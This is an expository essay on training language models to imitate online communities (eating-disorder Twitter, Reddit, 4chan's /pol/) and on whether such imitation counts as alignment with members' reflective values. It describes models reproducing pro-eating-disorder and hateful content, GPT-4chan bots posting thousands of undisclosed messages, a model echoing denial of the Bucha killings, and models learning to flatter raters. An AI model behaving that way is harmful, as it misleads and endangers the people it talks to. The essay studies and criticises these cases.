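# Imitating an Online Community's Discourse or Serving Its Members' Endorsed Values

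## What separates a community's discourse from its members' endorsed values?

A language model produces text by predicting, from the words so far, which words are likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on a very large and mixed body of writing. Further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts is called fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on the posts of a single online community comes to write much as that community's members do. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on tweets from six communities concerned with dieting, body image and eating disorders. They call this "aligning" a model to a community. Elsewhere in AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to act according to human intentions or values.

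A community's discourse is what its members post, including its content, tone and style. Their endorsed values are what they would stand by after informed reflection. The two can differ, since most people have posted things they would not stand by. An alignment target is whatever a developer intends the model's behaviour to match or serve, and any community offers several.

### One thread, five targets

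Suppose a member of a forum for amateur runners writes that her shin has hurt for three weeks, worst at one spot the size of a coin, and that she has a marathon in twelve days. She asks whether she should run it.

Suppose a runner with pain at a single point on her leg bone asks a running forum whether she should race. Forty people answer, and most tell her to tape the leg, take ibuprofen and get to the start line. The reply with the most votes is a joke that legs grow back but entry fees don't. The forum's rules, which its two moderators wrote years ago, forbid medical advice. The moderators also ran a poll last spring, and members said they wanted fewer jokes and more first-hand accounts from people who had trained through an injury. Nobody in the thread mentions that pain like hers can mean a stress fracture, which running can make much worse. Suppose also that most members would want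 her to stay off the leg until a doctor had looked at it, if they knew this and had an evening to discuss it with two regulars who each lost a year to running on a stress fracture.

A developer who wants a model to answer such questions "for the community" has five things to fit it to.

| Target | Reply the model would tend to give |
|---|---|
| The posts | "Twelve days is ages. Tape it, two ibuprofen, see you at the start." |
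| The votes on the posts | The joke about entry fees, or another like it |
| The written rules | "We can't give medical advice here. Please see a doctor." |
| What members say they want | A detailed account of how someone with sore shins got through the last fortnight: three days off, pool running, a test jog |
| What members would endorse on reflection | "One sore spot on the bone could be a stress fracture. Don't run on it until someone has scanned it. There are other races." |

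The replies based on the written rules and on the members' reflection both advise her to see a doctor, but the rules-based reply would be the same for a blister and gives her no reason to go. The reply based on the poll is arguably the most dangerous of the five, since it is a careful plan for running on what may be a broken bone. The members answered the poll sincerely, but they weren't thinking of a case like hers.

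The last row of the example's table is stipulated. A developer can download a forum's posts and votes, copy its rules and poll its members, but no forum has a record of what its members would conclude if they knew more and thought longer. The best-known AI proposal for working out such conclusions, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), would have a powerful system determine what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to deliberate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes that proposal as a precursor of its own approach but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. The forty runners in the example might not converge on one either.

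The five targets often agree. If the member had asked how to lace her shoes, the posts, the votes, the poll and an evening's reflection would probably all have produced the same answer, and no rule would have forbidden it. Posts can therefore look like a reasonable stand-in for values, and the problem appears only in some threads.

### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists describe part of this difference as one between descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, and injunctive norms, which are what most of them approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), who draw this distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, add that the two are easy to confuse because what people approve of is often what they typically do.

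To separate what people do from what they approve of, researchers studied littering, which nearly everybody disapproves of and many people do anyway. In their first experiment, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a parking garage with no bins and found a large handbill under the windshield wiper. The researchers had scattered wrappers, cups and cigarette butts on the floor for some visitors and cleaned it for others. In the littered garage 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. The difference was larger when a confederate drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the visitor (54% against 6%) than when the confederate just walked past (32% against 14%).

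The researchers alternated the garage between clean and littered in two-hour blocks, and public disapproval of littering can hardly have changed that often. The litter changed the visible evidence of what other people did. A model trained on the behaviour of drivers in the littered garage would learn that people often drop handbills on the ground, but the record of that behaviour would contain very little evidence that most of those drivers thought littering was wrong.

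One prediction of the theory has held up less well, though the distinction itself does not depend on it. Cialdini and colleagues predicted that a single piece of litter in an otherwise clean place would reduce littering by making the cleanliness conspicuous. At an amusement park, the rate fell from 18% to 10%, but the drop was not statistically significant. In a 2021 replication, summarised in the open textbook chapter FORRT's *Social Norms*, Bergquist and colleagues confirmed that the state of the surroundings affects littering, but observed that even one piece of litter can lead people to break the rule.

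On the runners' forum, the posts record a descriptive norm (people here tell each other to run through pain). The written rules are somebody's attempt to set down an injunctive one. Votes are harder to classify, because an upvote looks like approval, which suggests an injunctive norm, but voting is also something members do for many reasons. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) train models on what communities accept, as shown by votes, replies, reposts and whether posts survive moderation. They call these acceptance signals descriptive and warn against reading them as endorsement or consent.

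Injunctive norms also differ from endorsed values. The runners may well sincerely disapprove of anyone who drops out of a race, but that disapproval is part of what gets people hurt, and an evening with the two injured regulars might change it.

### Revealed and stated preferences

Economists draw a similar distinction, usually for one person at a time. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Sometimes it is sensible to assume that the two coincide. The abstract lists five conditions that make a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that involve trade-offs between outcomes at different times.

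An online forum routinely meets most of these conditions. Most people who open the thread about the shin will read it without replying, and an observer can learn almost nothing from their silence. Few of those who do reply have ever had a stress fracture. They get their laugh immediately, while the person who ends up limping twelve days later is someone else.

A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. There is some support for using it to correct a revealed preference. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people say they want AI systems to be accurate and honest, yet when they rate answers on the spot they tend to reward the ones that agree with them. Models trained on such ratings learn to flatter, so the stated preference looks like the better guide in this case.

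But asking members what they want also has problems. Chu and colleagues prefer posts to surveys partly because stigma and the wish to look good affect how people answer questions on sensitive subjects, such as mental health. A person may tell a researcher that she eats sensibly but describe how she really eats when posting anonymously. The 2008 paper on revealed preferences seems right to list reported preferences as one of six approaches that jointly help identify normative preferences. Others include informed preferences and choices that people make actively rather than by default. What members say they want and what they do are therefore both evidence about what they would endorse, but neither is enough alone.

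### Gabriel's list of targets

The most widely used catalogue of alignment targets comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six:

- Instructions: the system does what a person tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the person meant.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows that he or she prefers.
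- Informed preferences, which the article's abstract calls ideal preferences: it does what the person would want if rational and informed.
- Interest or well-being: it does what is best for the person, objectively speaking.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or the society defines that.

Gabriel moves down his list of six because each entry has a fault that the next is meant to repair. A system that follows instructions too literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be ill-informed or cruel. He objects to revealed preferences because people choose things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live (some of them malicious), and those who have had little learn to want little. Informed preferences deal with ignorance and bad reasoning, but a well-informed person can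 still want to hurt somebody. Interests leave open what to do when one person's good comes at another's expense, since stealing may be in the thief's interest and still be wrong. He favours principles that combine several of the six, are chosen by a fair process, and can win what he calls reflective endorsement from people with different moral beliefs.

This list has no entry for a system that imitates what people do, and it is not obvious that anyone would have thought to include one. The nearest entry is revealed preferences, but it fits poorly. To infer a preference from behaviour, an observer has to ask what the person was trying to get, while imitation copies the behaviour without asking. For example, a member who loses his temper in every thread about cyclists has not shown that he wants an assistant that loses its temper.

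Votes fit the third entry much better, since a vote is at least a choice about somebody's post. But many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, a difficulty Gabriel takes from the machine-learning literature. A member might vote for the entry-fee joke because they find it funny, agree that she should race, or like the person who wrote it. The forum's rules are instructions, but the moderators issued them, not the members. Answers to the poll come closest to expressed intentions.

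Endorsed values fall between informed preferences and values. They depend on what people would want if they knew more, as informed preferences do, but like values they also concern what is worth wanting as well as how to get it. They differ from interests, because a doctor could know what is best for the runners even if they would never agree with her, however much they reflected.

This leaves "values" rather vague, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes the same criticism of Gabriel's definition. It suggests treating values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely means to something else. This definition is practical because researchers can ask people about real choices. One of the runners might recall telling a friend to skip a race, and say she based that advice on whether he would still be running in ten years.

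The list was written mostly for one person and one machine. A community raises the additional question of whose preferences or values count, and the forty people who replied are only part of the membership. Gerard and Volkova note that lurkers, who read but seldom post, and members who have left contribute nothing to the acceptance signals their method learns from, although a model built on those signals may affect them.

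### Is a faithful imitator an aligned one?

The answer depends partly on what people mean by "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) observes that researchers disagree about both what they are trying to align and what properties it should have. In the usage it labels "Alignment as Fine-Tuning", a language model is aligned if its observable behaviour fits what its users or developers want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment can be tested only against a target that someone specifies in advance. He separates three problems in specifying one: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people actually want, and dealing with changes in the target, which the AI system itself may cause.

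Chu and colleagues count a model as better aligned the more closely its output resembles the community's own posts, and by that standard their claim holds. They include members' tweets word for word in the training data. For one community, which promotes eating disorders, success includes reproducing harmful content about as often as members do. They wanted a research stand-in for a community that is hard to survey, so that they could screen it for risk, and a model that cleaned up the discourse would have failed at that purpose. An assistant that talked to members in the same voice should be judged differently, and I doubt that the word "aligned" should cover both without qualification.

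Philosophers have long objected to treating resemblance to a community as enough. Gabriel uses the distinction between facts and values to argue that studying what people do cannot by itself settle what an AI system ought to do, because the people could be mistaken. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment with values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a system trained to please a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice. Kazeev and Phan go further. They object to using AI to reproduce the spread of views in a population, prejudices included, and would hold every system to minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the local majority prefers.

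Gabriel allows that it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, since shared ideals help people cooperate and solve collective problems. Outsiders who overrule a community's discourse in the name of its "real" values may also be substituting their own, whereas the posts at least come from members. However, Gabriel's argument concerns beliefs about what is good, and a corpus of posts contains much besides those beliefs.

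A model that mimics a platform may be aligned with its community, in the only sense that anyone can measure at scale, or it may be evidence that imitating what members say is a bad target, because the better the model gets at it, the more faithfully it repeats what they would disown. Which reading is right depends on how far posts and votes depart from what members value, and on whether anyone can find out what members would endorse well enough to make that the target instead.

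## How is a model trained to talk like a community, and what counts as success?

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a community's posts has the same objective as the general training before it and differs only in the texts used. At each point in a text, training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. What a model learns about a community this way comes from that objective and the choice of posts.

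### The imitation objective

The error on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. An expected token adds little to the error and a surprising one adds a lot. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and the errors over a whole post sum to the negative logarithm of the probability of that post. For some given opening post, let p(y) be the share of the community's replies that consist of the text y, and let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The average error, or loss, is

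L = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

and it splits into two parts:

L = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first part is the entropy of the posts, which measures how varied they are. It doesn't contain q, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p everywhere and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore means making q resemble p. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this derivation, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes from the same equivalence that the goal of fine-tuning is to imitate the training set.

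Suppose that 70% of replies to questions about sore shins on the runners' forum say to tape the leg, 25% are jokes and 5% say to stop running. A model that produces these replies in the same proportions has a loss of 0.75 (with natural logarithms), the lowest possible. A more careful model that says to stop 90% of the time, and divides the rest evenly between tape and jokes, has a loss of 2.85. Fine-tuning would make the careful model less cautious until it said to stop only 5% of the time.

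The formula for plain fine-tuning on posts has no term for members' welfare or approval, so a post that its writer later regretted counts as much as any other. A developer can account for approval by training only on posts with many votes, or by using acceptance signals as Gerard and Volkova do.

The KL divergence is also asymmetric. If members write something to which the model gives almost no probability, the ratio p/q becomes very large and the loss climbs. The loss rises much less when the model gives a little probability to texts that nobody would post. Training therefore penalizes a model more for leaving out a rare kind of abuse than for producing some harmless nonsense.

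*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes each training response as a "golden answer" from an "expert policy". Those terms fit answers that a company pays skilled people to write, but a model trained on a forum learns from whoever happened to reply.

In practice, fine-tuning only approaches the minimum, because the posts are a finite sample and the model keeps some of its original behavior. Developers also vary the set-up. For example, *RedditPersona* (2026) trains one small add-on to a three-billion-parameter model on the pooled comments of ten communities. The instructions identify the community, so a single model can write in the style of any of the ten.

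### Six communities from 2.6 million tweets

Chu and colleagues searched Twitter for terms related to eating disorders, dieting and body image, and collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users, posted between October 2022 and March 2023. They built a network linking users who retweeted each other, then ran an algorithm that finds densely connected clusters. GPT-4 summarised a sample of 200 posts from each cluster. The researchers read these summaries and merged similar clusters into six communities: pro-eating-disorder, anti-eating-disorder, keto and diet, body image, healthy lifestyle and weight loss, and weight-loss drugs.

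Users didn't formally join these communities, as they would a forum. Many users in the pro-eating-disorder clusters identify themselves with the tag "edtwt", but anti-eating-disorder users also write it constantly, mostly to attack those users. Retweets could therefore separate the two groups when a keyword search could not.

The researchers then removed retweets and comments, stripped out links, hashtags and emojis, and measured each remaining tweet's perplexity, which is how poorly a separate language model predicts the text. They kept up to 10,000 of the lowest-perplexity tweets per community, though the body image community had only 3,300 and the anti-eating-disorder community 2,900. The clusters behind the pro-eating-disorder community held about a million tweets before cleaning, so its model was trained on about 1% of them, and those were the more conventional ones. This means p in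 the derivation above was a cleaned-up version of what members wrote.

Each tweet then became, word for word, the correct response to one of twenty instructions, such as "What would you tweet?" So that the model could still do other tasks, the researchers added 52,000 general-purpose examples from an existing collection. Tweets made up at most 16% of the training data, and about 5% for the anti-eating-disorder model. Fine-tuning Llama-3, an openly available model from Meta, took about three hours per community on four processors.

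To test the result, they had each model write 1,000 tweets on each of 27 topics, including fasting and body dysmorphia. They removed duplicates, incoherent output and anything that closely copied a real tweet. For comparison, they took a model without fine-tuning, put 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt and told it to write like a member.

Chu and colleagues measured resemblance in authenticity, emotional tone, toxicity and harm. The fine-tuned models did better on most of the measures:

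- One annotator with expertise in eating disorders on social media compared 300 pairs of tweets and chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match 248 times. The criteria included in-group vocabulary, typical themes, capitalisation and coherence.
- A classifier that had learned to tell the six communities apart from real tweets scored 0.53 on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on those of the prompted model. It scored only 0.74 on real tweets it had not seen, and guessing would give about 0.17.
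- In meaning, as measured by a standard distance between two bodies of text, the fine-tuned tweets were closer to the originals in five communities out of six. For weight-loss drugs they were much further away (1.99 against 0.90).
- The mix of emotions and the spread of toxicity scores were closer to the originals for most communities.

The 248 choices are good evidence that fine-tuning captures how a community talks better than a long prompt does, though they reflect only one outsider's judgment. The classifier result is weaker than it looks in isolation, because 0.53 is still far from the figure for real tweets.

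Toxicity scores need careful interpretation because the most toxic real tweets came from the anti-eating-disorder community, whose members are often furious. Software that detects rudeness will flag their insults but may miss a friendly tweet with tips on how to starve. The researchers therefore measured harm separately, defining it as promoting or glorifying unhealthy dieting and body objectification. Two expert annotators labelled 360 tweets, a third of them real and the rest from the two kinds of model, but agreed on a harm category for only 41. That is fewer than five tweets for each combination of source and category, too few to support the paper's claim that fine-tuning reproduces a community's pattern of harm.

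Agreement between the annotators was also modest. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.453 for whether a tweet was harmful and 0.617 for the type of harm. The paper's limitations section gives a lower range, 0.384 to 0.519, and attributes the disagreement partly to categories that were new and still changing. If two experts often disagree about which tweets are harmful, a claim to have matched the level of harm can't be very precise.

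### The eating-disorder screener

The researchers then gave the models the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener, which asks people about their weight, fears and eating habits. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers took the most common answer. Five of the questions give a score from 0 to 100 for concern about weight and shape. Three further criteria cover the importance of weight compared with other things in life, at least moderate fear of gaining three pounds, and behaviour such as vomiting, fasting or excessive exercise.

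| Model fine-tuned on | Weight-concern score | Further risk criteria met, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Keto and diet | 33.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Body image | 15.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | 1 of 3 |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 13.3 | 0 of 3 |

The scores fall in roughly the order that anyone who had read the tweets would predict, and Chu and colleagues offer that as support. But when asked how much it worried about weight and shape compared with people its age, the pro-eating-disorder model most often answered "a little less". It also answered that it felt fat only sometimes. People who trade fasting strategies and pictures of extreme thinness seem unlikely to answer that way.

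The published results also wrongly mark the anti-eating-disorder model as not meeting the fear criterion. Its most common answer was that it was moderately afraid of gaining three pounds, which meets the criterion under the paper's own rule. The score of 13.3 can be reached only by including that answer. The community still looks less at risk than the pro-eating-disorder one, but not free of risk.

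More seriously, no member of any of the six communities took the screener, so nobody knows whether the members' scores would resemble those of their models. The researchers reasonably considered it impractical and possibly unethical to screen individuals in these spaces, but without that screening the scores describe only the six models. A model could write convincing tweets and still poorly predict how the people who wrote the originals would answer the screener.

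The researchers intend the screening to help moderators and public-health workers, and they want human moderators to review what a model flags. They warn that diagnosing a whole community could lead to unjust bans and that heavy monitoring could drive people out of places where they find support. They also acknowledge that language changes over time, that the models can produce false or nonsensical text, and that predictions on unfamiliar topics may not match what members would say. They planned to release their code only on request because others could use the method to mass-produce harmful posts, much as the maker of GPT-4chan did with an abusive message board in 2022.

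### Surveys and votes as the standard

Other researchers have compared their models with something besides the posts. None of those discussed below reports asking members whether a model's output represented them, so each needed a substitute for the members' judgment.

In the earliest study, *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on the tweets of committed Republicans and Democrats, with 4.7 million tweets for each side. They gave the models sentence openings such as "X is the", where X was a politician or social group, and measured how favourable the completions were. They judged the models by how closely these results agreed with the American National Election Studies' April 2020 survey of 3,080 American adults, which covered 16 public figures and 14 groups. The fine-tuned models beat several baselines, including a version of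 the much larger GPT-3.

This is the closest any of these projects comes to asking members. The survey respondents deliberately reported their political views, and a model could sound exactly like Twitter and still fail the test. However, the respondents were a sample of American adults rather than the people whose tweets the models had learned from, and they rated politicians, not the models. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes extending the approach to states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts.

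Two years later, He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, replaced the survey respondents with another language model. They gave GPT-4o batches of 50 comments from each of eight Reddit forums (subreddits), five on politics and three on diet. GPT-4o wrote open-ended questions with an answer for each community, as well as multiple-choice questions with answers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 on the open-ended questions and answers and tested them on the multiple-choice questions.

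The researchers call GPT-4o's answers "semi-ground truths" and had human annotators check them. A model still succeeds in this study by agreeing with GPT-4o's interpretation of what a community thinks, based on its comments. If GPT-4o misread a sarcastic thread, the error could enter both the training data and the test, and a model that repeated it would score well. One advantage of the method over copying posts is that it tries to extract opinions and discard noise. He and colleagues state explicitly that they use "alignment" to mean only the alignment of views and opinions.

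Votes offer a third standard. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, built 12,149 test items from 6,919 subreddits and ran 17 models on them. GPT-4o first condensed each subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts into a short profile. The models then faced four tasks:

- pick which of about four real comments a community would prefer;
- predict how its preferences divide among the comments;
- write a reply in its manner;
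- identify the community from its pattern of preferences.

Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, so the researchers had to estimate the preferences. A score of +5 could come from 10 votes up and 5 down, or from 100 up and 95 down. They inferred the hidden counts of upvotes U and downvotes D with help from the upvote ratio of the post, then smoothed the estimate:

estimated share of upvotes = (a + U) / (a + b + U + D)

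The constants a and b also come from the post's upvote ratio, and they keep a comment with three votes from appearing to have unanimous approval. Finally, the researchers converted expected upvotes (a + U) into shares of the total for the comments being compared, so a comment with three times the expected upvotes of another counts as three times as preferred. The researchers call votes a proxy for collective preference.

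The best model on the first task, DeepSeek-V3, chose the community's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so this figure doesn't show what current systems can do. GPT-4o identified the right community 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when the researchers hid the preference distribution, so it was mostly recognising subject matter and wording.

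Three language models judged the written replies, under instructions to consider only how well a reply matched the profile's style and tone and to ignore how informative it was unless the profile called for information. By that standard, the joke about entry fees could beat sound advice about the shin. Three paid annotators confirmed that the judges' majority verdicts were usually right, but they too worked only from the written profile. GPT-4o wrote the profiles and was both one of the judges and one of the 17 models being judged.

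One result is weak evidence that sounding like a community and knowing what it upvotes are separate skills. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, was by far the best at writing in a community's manner but among the worst at picking that community's favourite comment. This may be an artefact, because the researchers capped every output at 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it answers. R1's accuracy on one of the multiple-choice measures was under 10%, far worse than guessing.

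*VASTU* (2026) also uses votes as its standard. Its models classify whether a comment would rank in the top 5% of its subreddit by upvotes, and the paper's subtitle uses the term "community values" for what they struggle to recognise.

### Reactions to new events

A model that matches a community's past posts might only be repeating them. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) tested this by having models respond to events the models could no longer recall. They studied Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, and conservative and liberal American Twitter users. They fine-tuned models on posts from before an event, then weakened the internal components most closely associated with knowledge of it and checked with several kinds of question that the models could not recover the facts.

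One of the events was the killing of civilians in Bucha, which came to light in April 2022 after Russian troops withdrew from the Ukrainian town. Two experts sorted some of the real posts by how their writers handled the evidence, and GPT-4 labelled the rest of the corpus. Some Russian bloggers, for instance, called the killings staged, while others cited officials and the lack of formal proof. Trained classifiers then sorted the models' replies. Success meant a low Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's mix of responses and the community's. This measure compares each mix with the average of the two, and runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

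The models stayed close to their own community after the deletion. Models with no community training, or trained on the opposing side, had average divergences between 0.300 and 0.435. The community models were also more consistent when the researchers repeated a prompt. Gerard and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general way of responding to uncertain news, not just particular facts.

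However, a one-line instruction to respond as a pro-Russian war blogger worked about as well as fine-tuning. The researchers had reasoned that if the models were only mimicking on the surface, such prompts should fail once the facts were deleted. The original model may instead have already contained a general picture of how pro-Russian bloggers talk, which an instruction is enough to bring out. If so, the result is weaker evidence of what a model learns from a community's own posts. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't guarantee the deletion was complete.

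No blogger judged any of the replies. In one published example, the fine-tuned Russian model dismissed reports from Bucha as "a carefully orchestrated information provocation". This counts in the model's favour by the study's measure, because many of the real bloggers said much the same. The researchers do not recommend such a model as an adviser. They present the result partly as a safety warning, since a test of factual recall would not detect the model's tendency toward denial.

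*HANDLE WITH CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested how well models predict a community's reaction to a particular piece of news. The study used 9,947 comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19, all from 2020 and from 207 subreddits, and included only the most upvoted direct replies to each post. GPT-5 labelled the tone of each comment with words such as "sarcastic" or "resentful". Two Gemini models then wrote comments on the same articles under three conditions: with no information about the community, with the subreddit's name, and with its name, its description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step. The models were not fine-tuned, and again nobody consulted the members.

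Information about the community generally improved the models' overall predictions. For example, their ranking of subreddits from most negative to most positive moved closer to the real one. Predictions for individual articles barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the general attitude right 63% of the time without any information about the community, 62% with the name, and 60% with the description and reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 59%, 63% and 62% under the same conditions. Repeating the attitude of the top comment would have scored 68%.

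A model can match a community's overall rate of sarcasm but miss its tone on particular articles. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sarcastic 37% of the time without information about the community and 22% with the fullest prompt. But the fullest prompt also lowered how often it matched a tone that members had used about the same article, from 36% to 31%, so it was apparently sarcastic about the wrong articles.

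Chu and colleagues compare emotion and toxicity using totals of this kind, pooled over thousands of tweets, so a model could match the overall mixture while getting most individual occasions wrong. A member who asks a question needs the model to get that particular occasion right. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the benefit also varied across communities. Between the barest prompt and the fullest, Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at matching the tone of 71 subreddits and worse at matching 103, and the researchers decline to guess what separates the two groups.

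## What did imitative models do once people used them?

The models in those studies wrote only for the researchers who tested them, but two others reached the public. GPT-4chan learned to imitate a message board's posts by training on them. Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, took on the tone of the posts it was answering, following instructions that were in place for 16 hours in July 2025.

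### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan in June 2022. It imitates /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Andrey Kurenkov, in an essay for The Gradient (2022), describes racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts as routine there. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters, on a published collection of about three and a half years of posts, from 2016 to 2019. *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) reports that the collection contains 3.3 million threads, and Annette Vee's essay *Automated Trolling* (2022) reports more than 134 million posts. By comparison, Chu and colleagues trained each of their eating-disorder models on at most 10,000 tweets.

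In the model card, the page documenting *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher wrote that its intended use is to "reproduce text according to the distribution of its input data", which is the imitation objective. He thought the model had met it. In his video, he called the model good "in a terrible sense" and said it had captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust of all information.

People who tried the model mostly agreed. In *This is the worst AI ever*, the Reddit thread where Kilcher announced the model, one user typed only "hi" and got a rant about immigrants and Black Americans. Another typed "The meaning of life" and got earnest advice about happiness and fulfilment, which a third user attributed to what remained of GPT-J. Bots running the model also wrote more than 30,000 posts on /pol/, where users were confused at first and worked out what was happening mainly from how often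 the bots posted. This evidence is informal, and much of it comes from people who were looking for amusement.

One research use of GPT-4chan requires only that it resemble /pol/. A researcher can compare the probabilities of the same sentence under GPT-4chan and the original GPT-J. A sentence that is much more probable under GPT-4chan resembles the talk on /pol/, and Kilcher reports promising first experiments in using this comparison to detect toxic text. It would presumably also flag the board's harmless slang.

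Researchers objected mainly to what Kilcher did with the model. On Hugging Face, where he had posted the model for download, a user opened a discussion called *Decision to Post*. The user accepted that someone might build and test such a model, but objected to letting it post thousands of unfiltered messages. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed and added that no ethics board would approve exposing teenagers to generated abuse without their consent. She wanted researchers to apply for access and sign an agreement, as they do for sensitive medical data. Kilcher asked for an example of a concrete harm that GPT-J, or a database of swear words, could not also cause. Kurenkov replied that a ready-made model saves work for anyone who wants to build a hate-speech bot. That seems right, but he was describing how the model makes harm easier, not a harm that anyone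 had documented.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But he at first kept the model available, with warnings and without the tool for trying it in a browser. The company then restricted access and soon removed the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and copies were circulating elsewhere. Later that month hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the model's deployment.

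None of these critics complained that the model was unlike /pol/. It met the objective on its card, which may have been reasonable for studying the board but was a poor one for talking to people. The card strongly recommends against real-world deployment without strict limits on scope, impact and duration. It is less clear whether the board's own users would stand by such output. In the Reddit thread, people who remembered 4chan's earlier years disagreed about how much of its bigotry had been sincere and how much was bait, and training on the posts does not distinguish between the two.

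### Was it more truthful than GPT-3?

Apart from its likeness to the board, Kilcher also praised the model's truthfulness, calling it "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there", according to AI Business's *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. If he was right, a model that imitated one of the internet's worst boards would have been more truthful than OpenAI's GPT-3, then among the best-known language models.

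Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they believe a common misconception. A model trained to imitate people can learn the misconception too, and Lin and colleagues call the resulting false answer an imitative falsehood. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned the errors in their training text more thoroughly.

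Each question in the multiple-choice version of the test has one correct answer and several wrong ones, and the test checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. GPT-4chan scored 0.225. Random guessing scores 0.226, a difference of less than one question out of 817.

GPT-J and GPT-3 scored slightly lower still. Models can score worse than chance on this test because the wrong options are popular errors, and a model that has absorbed those errors picks them more often than random guessing would. Kurenkov suggests that fine-tuning made GPT-4chan lose some misconceptions and answer more randomly, and that training GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even further. GPT-3 had another disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues had tested draft questions on its largest version and discarded those it reliably got right, leaving 437 of the final 817 questions. Kilcher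 claims in the card that GPT-4chan "significantly" outperforms the other two, but applies that word to any difference larger than the standard errors, which is a looser threshold than usual.

GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers. The scoring matters even more here, because Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is "No comment" or a true remark about something else. For this reason, they score informativeness separately. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

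A model with a distrustful tone could score well under that rule. If it has learned to sneer, it might answer the mirror question with "who told you that", which counts as truthful because it asserts nothing. The runner with the sore shin could get the same reply and learn nothing about her leg. But distrust should also lower the score on some questions. TruthfulQA includes a question about who really caused 9/11, and a model trained on /pol/ seems unlikely to give the official answer. Comparing scores by category would help show which effect was larger. Fine-tuning GPT-J on a similar amount of trusting, good-natured text would show whether tone mattered at all, which Kurenkov's explanation does not require.

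Lin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that training models on an objective other than imitating web text was a more promising way to make them truthful than making them bigger. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the test's makers in January 2025, reported that the highest scores now often came from the most capable models. It attributed part of this to later training aimed at truthfulness, but models without such training had also begun to improve with size.

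### 4chan posts as an ingredient

Other developers have continued to train on 4chan. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray offers models with 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained mostly on posts from 2023. The training data excludes /pol/ entirely, and v2ray praises it for its "coherent replies and nice topics". According to v2ray, the reasons for making the models are that talking to an artificial 4chan is fun and that probing them is one way to study the boards. An imitative model can serve both of these modest purposes.

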